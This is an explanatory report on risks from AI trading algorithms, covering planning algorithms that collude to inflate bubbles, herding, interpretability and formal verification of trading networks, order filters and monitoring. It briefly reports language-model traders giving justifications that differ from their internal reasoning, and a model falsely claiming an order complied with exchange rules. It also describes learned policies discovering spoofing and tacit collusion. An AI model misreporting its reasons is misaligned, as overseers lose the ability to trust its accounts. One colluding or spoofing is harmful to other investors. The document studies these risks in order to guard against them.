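*How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) presents newer research by Dou and Goldstein on algorithms that plan several steps ahead. The earlier programs mostly reacted to what had worked before. The newer ones also predict how their current trades will change the market they face later, so they can exploit investors who buy after prices rise.

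Suppose good news raises the true value of the index from 6,000 to 6,010. The speculators buy 1,000 contracts together at an average of 6,008. Trend followers see the rise and push the price to 6,025, and the speculators sell to them at an average of 6,018 before the price returns to 6,010. The speculators make 10 points per contract, which at $50 a point comes to $500,000, and the trend followers who bought near the top lose money. The scheme can also work in reverse, starting with a fall.

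Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains why this is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far above the true value, every speculator has a reason to sell before the others. If one speculator prevents a large bubble by refusing to join in at the start, the others have little means of punishing it. The simulated speculators still learned to coordinate through a more complicated set of price triggers, again without communicating. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market more fragile. Goldstein reports that the simpler programs did not follow this pattern.

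The example policy might learn to run such a scheme by starting small price moves and profiting from them. It might also fall victim to one if it has learned to buy whenever the last minute's price change is positive.

This research also shows a drawback of training in more realistic simulators. When simulated traders react to the policy's orders, spoofing can mislead them, and training may reinforce it. In a replay, the policy gains nothing from spoofing because it has no effect on other traders. FMSB considers it possible in principle for a learned market maker to discover spoofing by itself. The desk should therefore check how the policy earned its profits in the simulator, as well as how large they were.

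### Herding and Project Logos

Algorithms can also cause trouble without exploiting anyone, by reaching the same decision at the same time. This is an obvious concern with language models, since many firms may use the same few. In *Project Logos* (June 2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, described a way to study this. Its partners on the project are the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank.

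BIS's *Project Logos* will build a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The aim is to learn how the models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to the project's poster, it will also test whether the models amplify shocks and whether interventions change their behaviour. BIS has promised a working prototype and a report but has not yet published results. Even good results would apply more directly to a language-model agent that manages a portfolio than to the example policy, which quotes prices every second.

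*Ex Machina*, a paper from March 2026, suggests that learning algorithms won't all herd in the same way. It simulated mutual fund investors who each had to decide whether to withdraw money. Withdrawals impose costs on those who stay, so the fear that others will leave can start a run. Simple reinforcement-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. Language-model investors understood the structure of the problem but differed in what they expected others to do, which made the outcome harder to predict. A simulator that represents all AI traders with one type of algorithm could therefore mispredict how other types behave.

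### The dispute over risk to the whole market

The Bank of England has been warning about these interactions more often. In June, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all responded alike (The Business Times, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

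Hall explained such concerns in his 2024 speech, in which his imagined trader Flo could learn to collude or make shocks worse. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024), he also warned that widespread use of such models could make the market more correlated and less resilient.

FMSB, by contrast, wrote in February 2026 that the potential for AI to create risks to the whole market "appears limited" at present. It argues that trading models are not autonomous enough to create such risks, because people supervise them and can intervene, and separate controls check their orders before they reach the market. FMSB accepts that the risk would grow if AI traded without supervision or became part of the controls.

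Hall and FMSB disagree less than they seem to, because Hall is mainly describing what could happen and FMSB what firms do now. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no such risk from AI at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee took a similar view in April 2026 but warned that the risk could rise rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

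FMSB is probably right about the present, given how few firms report broadly autonomous agents, but its argument is weaker on herding. Controls at each firm can stop runaway orders, but they can't show that 150 firms, all within their limits, are about to sell the same thing. They can even worsen the problem if they force everyone to sell after similar losses, as seems to have happened to some quantitative funds in August 2007. FMSB's example of bond market makers includes two learned algorithms that stop quoting at the same moment. FMSB says firms already deal with such correlations when they validate and monitor models, but a firm validating its own model usually has no access to its competitors' models.

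### What one firm can test without seeing its rivals

The risk manager can begin by running the example policy in a reactive simulator and recording how much it sells after a fall in price. Suppose that in a thin market, every 100 contracts sold lower the index by one point, and the policy sells six contracts for each point it falls. If another trader sells 100 contracts, the policy sells six, which lowers the price slightly more, so it sells a fraction of a contract more on average. Total sales come to

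100 / (1 − 0.06) = 106

Suppose a policy sells six contracts for each point the price falls, and every 100 contracts sold lower the price by one point. If ten firms run this policy, an initial sale of 100 contracts leads them to sell 60, then 36, and so on. Total sales, including the first 100, are 100/(1 − 0.6), or 250. If 17 firms run it, they sell 102 contracts after the first one-point fall. Each round of selling is then larger than the last, and it continues until the policies reach their position limits or new buyers arrive.

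The firm can find this number without knowing its rivals' code, then judge whether a crowd of that size is plausible. Seventeen policies with 500 contracts each hold 8,500 contracts. Exchanges publish the total number of contracts outstanding, and if that is 2 million, the crowd holds less than half a percent of it. A crowd that small is plausible, so the risk manager could not dismiss the danger. If the desk changed the policy to sell one contract per point instead of six, it would take 100 copies to start the same spiral.

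Real rivals are not exact copies of the algorithm, so the risk manager should also vary the other traders. Some simulations could include market makers that leave early, while others could include strong trend followers or a large forced seller. If the algorithm makes prices fall further in nearly all of them, that is good evidence of a fault, even though none of the simulators is accurate. If it fails in only one, someone should check whether the traders in that simulator behave plausibly. Even if it passes all of them, the risk manager can't calculate its probability of failure in a real crisis, because nobody knows how likely each simulated market is.

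A similar test can check whether other traders could exploit the policy. The tester pushes the price up for a minute, then lets it fall, to see whether the policy buys near the top. To look for collusion through price triggers, the tester can run several copies of the policy together, add a trader that briefly offers better prices, and watch how the copies respond. It is normal for them to compete with the newcomer. But if they trade at a loss until it leaves and then all return to wide quotes, the risk manager should find out why before approving the policy.

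None of these tests can show how many other firms have similar policies, so they can't show whether 17 copies is a remote possibility or a common situation. A supervisor could get closer to an answer by asking each firm how many contracts its algorithm sells per point in a set of standard falls, and adding up the replies. The firms would not have to reveal their algorithms, but each reply would be only as reliable as the simulator used to produce it.

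## Explanations of an algorithm's decisions

Simulation tests show how the example policy trades, but only in markets that someone thought to simulate. If the desk could explain why the policy sells, the risk manager might be able to predict its orders in other markets.

The desk could trade with a model that is simple enough to read, like the market maker with three hand-written rules. Or it could keep the neural network and add an explanation afterwards, such as a score for how much each input contributed to an order. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an added explanation has to be wrong in some cases. If it matched the network everywhere, the firm could trade with the explanation and wouldn't need the network. The risk manager doesn't know in advance where the errors are, and they could well occur in unusual markets.

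### Shapley values

Shapley values are among the most common scores for inputs. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a trading policy, they divide an order among the inputs. The value for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the order the policy sends when the inputs in *S* have their current values and the rest have baseline values, such as those of a calm market. The formula is equivalent to switching the inputs from baseline to current values one at a time, in every possible sequence, and averaging how much the order changes when input *i* switches.

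Suppose two simple policies each receive two warning signals, one for high volatility and one for wide spreads (large gaps between the best buying and selling prices). In the baseline, both signals are off.

| Warnings on | Policy A sells | Policy B sells |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Volatility only | 0 | 50 |
| Spreads only | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

When both warnings are on, the Shapley value for volatility under policy A is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50, because switching on the volatility warning changes nothing if it comes first and adds 100 contracts if it comes second. Under policy B it is ½ × 50 + ½ × 50 = 50. The values for wide spreads are also 50 under both policies, so the two explanations are identical.

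If the warnings have always appeared together in the data, the policies also look the same in a backtest. If volatility then jumps while spreads stay narrow, policy B sells 50 contracts and policy A sells nothing. If each starts with 400 contracts and repeats its decision every minute, B has sold everything after eight minutes, while A still has $120 million of exposure.

The calculation ran both policies with only one warning on and got 0 for A and 50 for B, but averaging then removed the difference. The risk manager would have learned more from the four rows of the table.

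Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit on methods that score how much each input contributes to a model's output. Their theorem covers methods, such as Shapley values, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average baseline output, and which give each input the score it would have alone if the inputs don't interact. Among reasonably flexible models, including most neural networks, there are endless pairs that have the same scores but behave differently when an input changes. Someone who uses the scores to predict whether raising an input will raise or lower the output is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

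This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative for a particular network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They suggest deciding exactly what to find out about the model, then running it many times with changed inputs.

### Simpler copies of the policy

A *surrogate policy* is a simple model that the desk trains to imitate the opaque one. *Fidelity* measures how well it does so. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines it as the percentage of states in which both policies take the same action.

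*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) describes a surrogate for a policy that traded one unit of an asset using order-book data. The original policy was a large collection of decision trees, and a standard measure of importance suggested that most of its inputs mattered. The surrogate was a weighted sum of the inputs, trained with extra weight on decisions where the wrong action would cost the most. It followed a simple rule, buying when the best bid was for more units than the best offer and betting on a fall when it was for fewer. The researchers considered its profits satisfactory compared with the original's, though neither policy paid trading costs.

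Fidelity is a poor guide to behaviour in a crisis, because crises make up so little of the data. Suppose a surrogate of the example policy is wrong throughout four half-hour crashes and right the rest of the time. Its fidelity is still 99.99%, because it is wrong in only 7,200 of 59 million seconds.

A surrogate can also match the original's decisions while using different inputs. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict who will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a surrogate that used race, and accused COMPAS of using it too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those. If mornings are usually the most volatile part of the session, a surrogate of the example policy might use volatility where the network uses the time of day, and the two would disagree on the first volatile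 afternoon.

### Policies that people can read

Rudin wants people to use readable models for important decisions. She says they need not be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities rather than, say, pixels. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. When her team predicted failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped them find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

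It is unclear how far this applies to market making. A market maker earns very little per trade, so a 1% difference in accuracy might matter more than it does for a power grid. The risk manager could ask the desk to build the best readable policy it can and compare it with the network. If the network earns $40,000 a day and the readable policy $36,000, the firm gains about $1 million a year by using a policy it can't read, which is a third of what that policy may lose in one day.

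Some recent trading systems are designed to be readable. Language models assembled strategies for Gençay whose rules show an auditor, for example, that a strategy buys shares that have risen over 252 days. *SHARP* (2026) describes a language-model trader with a limited number of rules, each linking a condition to an action. Updates change individual rules instead of rewriting the whole prompt. People can read the rules, but a language model still applies them to the news, and that step remains opaque.

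A policy can also be partly readable. In *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025), a study of solar power trading, a weighted sum of the inputs explains 56% of the variance in the policy's output. The unexplained 44% could include most of what the policy does in extreme conditions.

A trading rule can be easy to understand and still be dangerous. The algorithm behind the large sale in May 2010 followed a rule that fits in one sentence, but to foresee the crash, someone would also have had to know how other traders would react.

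### Looking inside the network

Researchers also try to work out what a network's internal units respond to, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the units' activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as a falling market.

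*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a network trained on about 21 years of daily data for large US shares. At first, the features identified rising, falling and sideways markets perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct.) But three of the network's inputs overlapped with the definition of the market types, and the network had also been trained to classify those types as a side task.

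After the researchers removed both and corrected the list of companies, the score fell to 0.398. A simple model using the raw inputs scored 0.435, and features from an untrained network with random parameters scored 0.364. A risk manager who had seen only the first result might have believed that the network detected falling markets and would adapt to them.

A few features tracked an index of financial stress that was not among the network's inputs, with correlations of up to 0.79. But its inputs included recent volatility, which tends to rise with stress, so the features may only have reflected that. The network also had no skill at forecasting returns, and a better one might contain more to find.

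Evidence from language-model traders is mixed. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports that the agents' internal representations of their plans shift before drawdowns, which could provide an early warning. Barton and colleagues had a small language model, which did no trading itself, read the same information as their trading agents, and used its internal activity to predict which positions would end in liquidation. Flagging the riskiest tenth of positions caught 71 of 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a method based on 25 ordinary measures. The improvement appeared only after the small model had read the agent's order, so the method might help to screen orders, but it gave no warning before the agent had decided.

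### Reasons that a language model gives

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, warns that an agent's written explanation for a trade "is not a record of why it acted". In Alpha Arena, a trading contest between models, every order came with a justification, but one model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. The survey also cites financial classification tests in which the inputs that models said mattered did not match those that drove their answers. Kong and colleagues warn that models can invent a coherent story after reaching an answer.

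The reasons an algorithm gives for its decisions can be wrong even about simple facts. In *ReguSim* (2026), a simulation of trading under market rules, a DeepSeek model noted that a Chinese share had risen 15.4%, far beyond its 10% daily limit. It then placed an order to take profits and wrote that the order complied with all the rules, but the simulated exchange rejected it.

In the study by Barton and colleagues, the agents that ignored volatility when choosing their leverage mostly followed a risk setting that their users had chosen. If one of these agents had justified its leverage by describing the market, it would therefore usually have given the wrong reason.

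A tester can check a stated reason by removing it. If the agent attributes a sale to an analyst's downgrade, the tester can repeat the decision many times with and without the downgrade. If the agent sells 80% of the time either way, the downgrade was not the reason.

### Whether firms should have to explain their algorithms

According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), trading algorithms "should be explainable", and firms are responsible for explaining adequately how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The non-binding briefing bases this expectation on an EU rule that compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work.

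In the same month, FMSB argued that attempts to explain how complex models work "will face practical limits". It wants firms to concentrate on monitoring the models' outputs and on independent controls, mainly because a firm can judge results without knowing what caused them. For example, a firm may not know why a model forecast a certain price, but it can check later whether the forecast was accurate.

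That works well for price forecasts, because a firm can check thousands of them a day, but badly for crashes, because the firm learns the result only as it takes the loss. FMSB also accepts that opacity has drawbacks. In one of its illustrative cases, a firm can't tell a client why a model gave the client a worse price, so it struggles to show that it treated the client fairly.

Hall supports efforts to interpret models but warns that one simplified interpretation can fit several subtly different models, as it did for policies A and B. He therefore wants managers to understand an algorithm more deeply than its simplified explanation allows, and he holds them responsible for any harm the differences cause. He suggests using neural networks to discover trading signals and simpler, more predictable programs to trade on them, which he understood some firms were already doing. Rudin also accepts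 opaque models as research tools.

ESMA and FMSB differ more in wording than in substance. A firm can give compliance staff a general understanding of the example policy by describing its 24 inputs, its reward, the limits on its orders and how it responded in tests, without interpreting any of its 73,000 parameters. FMSB is probably right that explanations of the network's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to justify letting it trade. But its alternative depends heavily on the independent controls, because monitoring can reveal a fault in how the policy handles a crash only once the crash has begun. Rudin's position is the most convincing wherever a readable policy earns nearly as much as an opaque one.

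### Finding bad inputs and choosing what to test

Explanations are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a surrogate suggests that the example policy buys whenever the best bid is large, as in the study by Dispoto and colleagues, the risk manager can test whether a rival could spoof it into buying.

Explanations can also reveal that a policy relies on an input that should be irrelevant. Suppose the policy sells 100 contracts in a replayed crash, and the Shapley value for the time of day is 60. The desk finds that the worst falls in the training data all happened in the afternoon. The policy may have learned to sell during crashes only in the afternoon. The risk manager can test this by replaying the same crash at ten in the morning and checking whether the policy still sells.

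An input with a low score can still affect the policy's decisions. For example, a hypothetical policy C sells 50 contracts when exactly one of the two warnings is on, and none otherwise. With both on, the Shapley value for volatility is ½ × 50 + ½ × (−50) = 0, and the value for spreads is also zero, even though either warning can change what the policy does. A nonzero score, if calculated exactly against a fixed baseline, proves that the policy reacts to that input in at least one combination.

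Direct tests would distinguish policies A, B and C. The example policy's 24 inputs form 276 pairs. Testing every combination of normal and extreme values takes four runs per pair, or 1,104 in total, which a computer can finish almost instantly. But some faults may appear only when many inputs are extreme at once, and testing every set of ten inputs the same way would take about two billion runs. These tests cover only two values of each input, whereas a mathematical proof can sometimes cover a whole range. When there are too many combinations to run, Shapley values and surrogates can help a risk manager choose which to try first.

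## Mathematical proofs about a trading network and its code

A test of the example policy shows what it does with one set of inputs, while a proof can show that something holds for every set of inputs in a range, even when there are infinitely many. For a rule as simple as *y* = 3*x* + 2, the proof needs only school algebra. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then 3*x* is between 0 and 3, so *y* is between 2 and 5.

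A neural network is a long chain of such steps, so a computer can reason about it in much the same way. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines the task with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition gives an output that meets the postcondition. A single input that meets the precondition but gives an output that fails the postcondition, called a counterexample, disproves the property.

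For the example policy, the risk manager might want proofs of these properties:

1. Bounded order size: for any order book within stated ranges, neither of the policy's orders is for more than 100 contracts.
2. No buying when full: whenever the policy holds 500 contracts, its buy order is for zero.
3. No large jumps: if the last minute's price change differs by a quarter-point and the other inputs stay the same, neither order changes by more than five contracts.

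The last property would rule out adversarial inputs in which a tiny price change turns a small sale into a huge one. All three proofs apply only within the stated ranges. If they assume that the index moves by at most 10% in a minute, the firm also needs a check that stops the policy when its input shows a larger move.

### Interval bounds on a toy network

Suppose a toy trading network has two inputs. The first, *x*₁, measures how far bids outnumber offers, from 0 to 1. The second, *x*₂, is the network's position as a fraction of its limit, from 0 to 0.5. The output *y* is the number of contracts to buy, and a negative *y* means selling. The network has two hidden units:

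*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂

To prove that this network never sells, a verifier can calculate the range of each unit from the ranges of the inputs, then use the unit ranges to calculate the range of *y*. The table shows the results for the full input ranges, then for each half of the range of *x*₁.

| *x*₁ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
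| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 6 |

Without the split, interval arithmetic cannot rule out that the network sells one contract, because it treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as if they could vary separately, even though they share the same inputs. The network could sell one contract only if *h*₁ were 0 while *h*₂ was 0.5. That is impossible, because *h*₁ is 0 only when *x*₁ is at most 0.25, and *h*₂ is 0.5 only when *x*₁ is 1.

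After the split, *y* is at least 0 in one half and at least 0.5 in the other, so the network never sells. The combined range of 0 to 6 is exact, because the network buys nothing when both inputs are 0 and buys six contracts when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0.

Modern verifiers reduce the need for splitting by bounding each unit with a formula in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. In the toy network, *h*₁ is never below (2*x*₁ − *x*₂)/9, and *h*₂ is never above (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/3. Substituting these into the formula for *y* gives

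*y* ≥ 3(2*x*₁ − *x*₂)/9 − 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂)/3 = −*x*₂

Since *x*₂ is at most 0.5, *y* is at least −0.5. This doesn't prove that the network never sells, but it is a tighter bound than −1 and required no split. Other fractions between 0 and 1 would work in place of one-ninth, and verifiers search for the ones that give the tightest bound.

The toy network's output also has no large jumps. When both units are above zero, *y* = 4*x*₁ − 5*x*₂ + 2. When only *h*₁ is above zero, *y* = 6*x*₁ − 3*x*₂. Otherwise, *y* is 0. A change of 0.01 in *x*₁ therefore never changes the order by more than 0.06 contracts.

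But a network that never sells could be dangerous to own, since it would keep its whole position through a crash. A proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists this among the main limits of formal verification, because many properties people care about have no mathematical form. The risk manager's rule of conduct avoids this problem by using a number, 10% of the bids, to stand in for a disorderly market.

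### What current verifiers can handle

Splitting quickly increases computing time. Cutting each of the example policy's 24 inputs in half once creates 2²⁴, or about 17 million, boxes, which would take a verifier more than six months to check at one second per box. Practical verifiers split only where it helps most, and often they split on whether a hidden unit is zero or positive rather than on the inputs.

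The best evidence on what these tools can do comes from an annual competition, most recently held in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, either proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on four groups of problems.

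| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

When researchers first ran verifiers on the aircraft problems, some runs took days and others never finished. The winning verifier now settles each problem in under two minutes.

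The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The problems for the large image classifier concerned changes to the pixels of particular images, a much narrower question than how a network behaves across its whole input range. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify even when small because they combine their inputs in more complicated ways. The winning tool's developers had proposed the transformer problems and left out the easiest ones, so its 61.5% understates how often it would succeed on typical ones. Another tool reported proofs for all 200, but the set contained few false properties that could have exposed a faulty proof.

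The example policy has 24 inputs and 73,000 parameters, well within the sizes that verifiers can handle. They could probably prove that its orders change little when the order book differs slightly from a recorded one. Even a million such proofs might not help in a crash, though, because the order book could be unlike any on record. A proof that covers every order book within wide ranges would be far more useful, but the only way to find out whether it is feasible is to try it on the actual network.

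The desk should also expect some of the properties it tries to prove to be false. The winner found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties of the sentence classifiers. Another 50 problems tested whether the aircraft networks were monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises, and all 50 properties were false. A risk manager might want a similar property for the example policy, such as that holding more contracts never makes it place a larger buy order. A counterexample would at least give the desk an exact market state to study and add to the training data.

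Verifiers are software too, and can give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Running two independently written verifiers is an easy precaution against such errors.

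Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the running network rounds every calculation. The risk manager can allow for this with a margin, for example by asking for a proof that orders never exceed 99 contracts when the real limit is 100.

### From one decision to a trading day

Even with a limit of 100 contracts per order, the policy could still buy 500 contracts in five seconds or lose $3 million by midday. Its losses over a day depend on how the market moves between its decisions, so a proof about those losses needs a model of the market.

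Engineers have obtained guarantees of this kind where physics provides the model. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, studied networks that tell a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network had four inputs and five layers of 25 units. Their method had three steps:

1. Divide the possible flight states into small cells, and use a verifier to find every instruction the network might give in each cell.
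2. Use equations of motion to work out where the aircraft could be one second later, with an assumed probability for each possible acceleration.
3. Assign a probability of 1 to cells in which the aircraft are dangerously close, and work backwards from those to all the others.

The bound for each cell assumes the worst instruction the network might give there and the worst cell that each outcome could lead to:

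bound(*c*) = max over instructions of Σ *p*ᵢ × [largest bound among the cells that outcome *i* can reach]

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*.

These worst-case assumptions add up. In a simplified version of the problem, the first attempt gave a bound of 100%, which is useless. Dividing the critical regions into smaller cells lowered it to 2.7%, but required 12 million cells. For the full problem, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft would pass close to each other, the chance of coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically was below 6.05%. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the example policy has six times as many.

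Even with unlimited computing power, a trading firm could not complete the second step with the same confidence. An aircraft's height one second from now follows from its current height, speed and acceleration, and its engines and wings limit how fast it can accelerate. The price of a futures contract one second from now depends on what other traders do. Their positions are hidden, some of them react to the policy's own orders, and no physical law stops the price from jumping 5%.

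The firm can still prove conditional guarantees. Suppose a verifier has proved that the example policy always tries to sell 100 contracts a minute in a falling market. If the index falls by 0.5% a minute and buyers take everything on offer, the policy holds 500, 400, 300, 200 and then 100 contracts over five minutes. Each contract loses $1,500 a minute, so the total loss is $2.25 million, within the daily limit. If buyers take only 50 contracts a minute, selling takes ten minutes and the loss is $4.1 million. If the index drops 5% before the policy can sell anything, the loss is $7.5 million. The proof about the network holds in all three cases, but the loss depends on the market assumptions.

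Katz and colleagues also stated that their guarantee holds only for their model of flight. That model included a 20% chance that a pilot told to climb or descend would accelerate the wrong way. An error in this figure would matter. Engineers can estimate it from flights and simulators, but a trading firm has only a few crises from which to estimate how quickly buyers disappear.

### Proofs about exchange and order-handling code

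Most of the code around a trading network is ordinary software, which engineers have decades of experience verifying. In *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, Passmore and Ignatovich (2017) argued for applying formal methods to finance. They also developed a tool called Imandra. An engineer writes a precise model of a program, and Imandra tries to prove or disprove statements about it.

One early subject was the bank UBS's dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display its orders. The SEC had fined UBS $14 million over unfairness in the venue's design. Imandra's *AI Case Study* describes a model built from UBS's public filing and lists the properties Imandra checked. One was that the ranking of orders is transitive, meaning that if order A ranks ahead of B, and B ahead of C, then A ranks ahead of C. Without this property, there is no consistent queue. Passmore (2024), in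 *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*, reports that the analysis found further problems in the design, though this is Imandra's account of its own product.

Researchers have since gone from checking designs to producing verified programs. In *Double Auctions* (2024), Garg, Raja and colleagues studied the auctions that many exchanges hold to set an opening price. The exchange collects orders, then matches as many as it can at a single price, giving priority to better-priced and earlier orders. Their proofs run to about 9,000 lines, and the proof-checking program Coq verified every step. Coq then generated a working auction program from the verified definitions.

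They also proved that any two auctions that follow these rules must give each order the same total quantity, even if they pair buyers and sellers differently. This makes it possible to check a real exchange without seeing its code, by comparing its results with the verified program's. Garg and colleagues did this for one day's auctions in the 100 largest stocks on an exchange that they do not name. In three of the stocks the results differed, because the exchange had not matched sell orders with no minimum price. They suspect the exchange was applying a rule they did not know about, so the differences may not have been faults.

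A trading firm could prove similar statements about its own systems, for instance that an order router never sends more shares than the customer ordered. Knight's router broke this rule in 2012. But a proof about Knight's new code would not have prevented the loss, because one of the eight servers was still running the old code. Passmore's approach accounts for this risk by also checking the production system. After proving that a design is correct, the firm uses the design to generate tests for that system, then compares the system's actual trading with the design.

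### A filter that corrects forbidden orders

In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) say it is unrealistic to verify every part of a complex autonomous system. They see more promise in designs that monitor and constrain the system while it runs. One such design, often called *shielding*, places a small program between the network and the outside world to correct any forbidden action.

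For the example policy's buy orders, the filter needs only two lines:

room = 500 − position − open buy orders

order sent = the smaller of the order requested and the room

If the policy holds 480 contracts, has open orders to buy 10 more and outputs an order for another 50, the filter sends an order for only 10.

To prove that the position never goes above 500, add the position and the open buy orders together. This total starts the day at 500 or less, and only a few events can change it:

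- A new buy order raises the total by no more than the room available, so the total stays at or below 500.
- When someone fills a buy order, those contracts move from open orders to the position, and the total stays the same.
- A sale or a confirmed cancellation lowers the total.

The total therefore never exceeds 500, and neither does the position. The same argument with the signs reversed covers sell orders. This proof holds for the whole day without any model of the market, unlike a proof about losses.

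The filter is far easier to verify than the network because it uses three numbers and no learned parameters, and its rule is almost the same as the property to be proved. A proof about the network has to account for 24 inputs and 73,000 parameters, and the desk must repeat it after every retraining. The proof about the filter doesn't depend on the network, so it would also hold for a language-model agent, which is much too large for the verifiers in the competition.

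This advantage disappears if the filter has to learn what to block. Xiang and colleagues describe a system in which a person blocks a learning program's dangerous actions until a second program has learned to block them. This may prevent many accidents, but anyone who wants a guarantee must also verify the second program, which is another neural network.

The proof also assumes that the filter's numbers are correct. Suppose the policy holds 480 contracts, sends the exchange a request to cancel an open order for 20, and immediately sends a new order for 20. If the filter stops counting the old order before the exchange confirms the cancellation, both orders could fill and leave the policy with 520 contracts. If the desk runs two copies of the policy and each filter counts only its own copy's trades, the firm could end up with 1,000.

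A filter can also conflict with the firm's other obligations. Suppose the firm has promised to quote both buy and sell prices for 80% of the session. It will break that promise if its position is full, and the filter therefore blocks every buy order, for more than 20% of the session. Writing the rules precisely enough for a proof tends to reveal such conflicts before trading starts.

The policy can still trade badly within its limits. It could buy 500 contracts just before a crash, and the filter would allow every order. But the risk manager can now cap the losses without understanding the network. Suppose the filter also enforces the daily loss limit, so that once the policy has lost $3 million it can only reduce its position. The most it can lose that day is then about $3 million plus the loss on 500 contracts from any further move against it. If the index fell by another 20.5%, as much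 as the S&P 500 fell on 19 October 1987, that maximum would be about $34 million, more than three times the deposit behind the position.

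## Live monitoring, trading limits and kill switches

An order filter can keep the example policy's position within 500 contracts, but a fall as large as the one in October 1987 would still cost the firm about $31 million on a full position. The firm would lose less if it noticed early that the market had become unfamiliar and cut the position before the worst of the fall. Statistical detectors can help it notice, but they are often slow, so the firm also needs limits that always apply and a way to switch the policy off.

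### Regime models

A market regime is a stretch of time in which prices, volatility and liquidity follow roughly stable patterns. A regime model estimates which regime the market is in. Its developers choose the number of regimes, fit each one to past data, and estimate how often the market moves between them. With each new return, the model raises the probability of the regimes in which that return was more likely.

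Suppose a model assumes the market is in either a calm regime, with daily volatility of 1%, or a stressed one, with 2%, and that returns follow a bell curve in both. Each day, a calm market has a 1% chance of becoming stressed, and a stressed market has a 5% chance of becoming calm. The model puts the probability of stress at 5% before the index falls 3%. Such a fall is 14.6 times as likely in the stressed regime, so the probability of stress rises to 43%. Another 3% move the next day raises it to 91%.

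The model can only assign the market to regimes its developers defined. If the index fell 10% in a day, the model would give the stressed regime a probability close to 1, even though a fall that large is five standard deviations in that regime and should almost never happen. It would also report a calm market on a day when bids vanished but the price barely moved, because returns are its only input.

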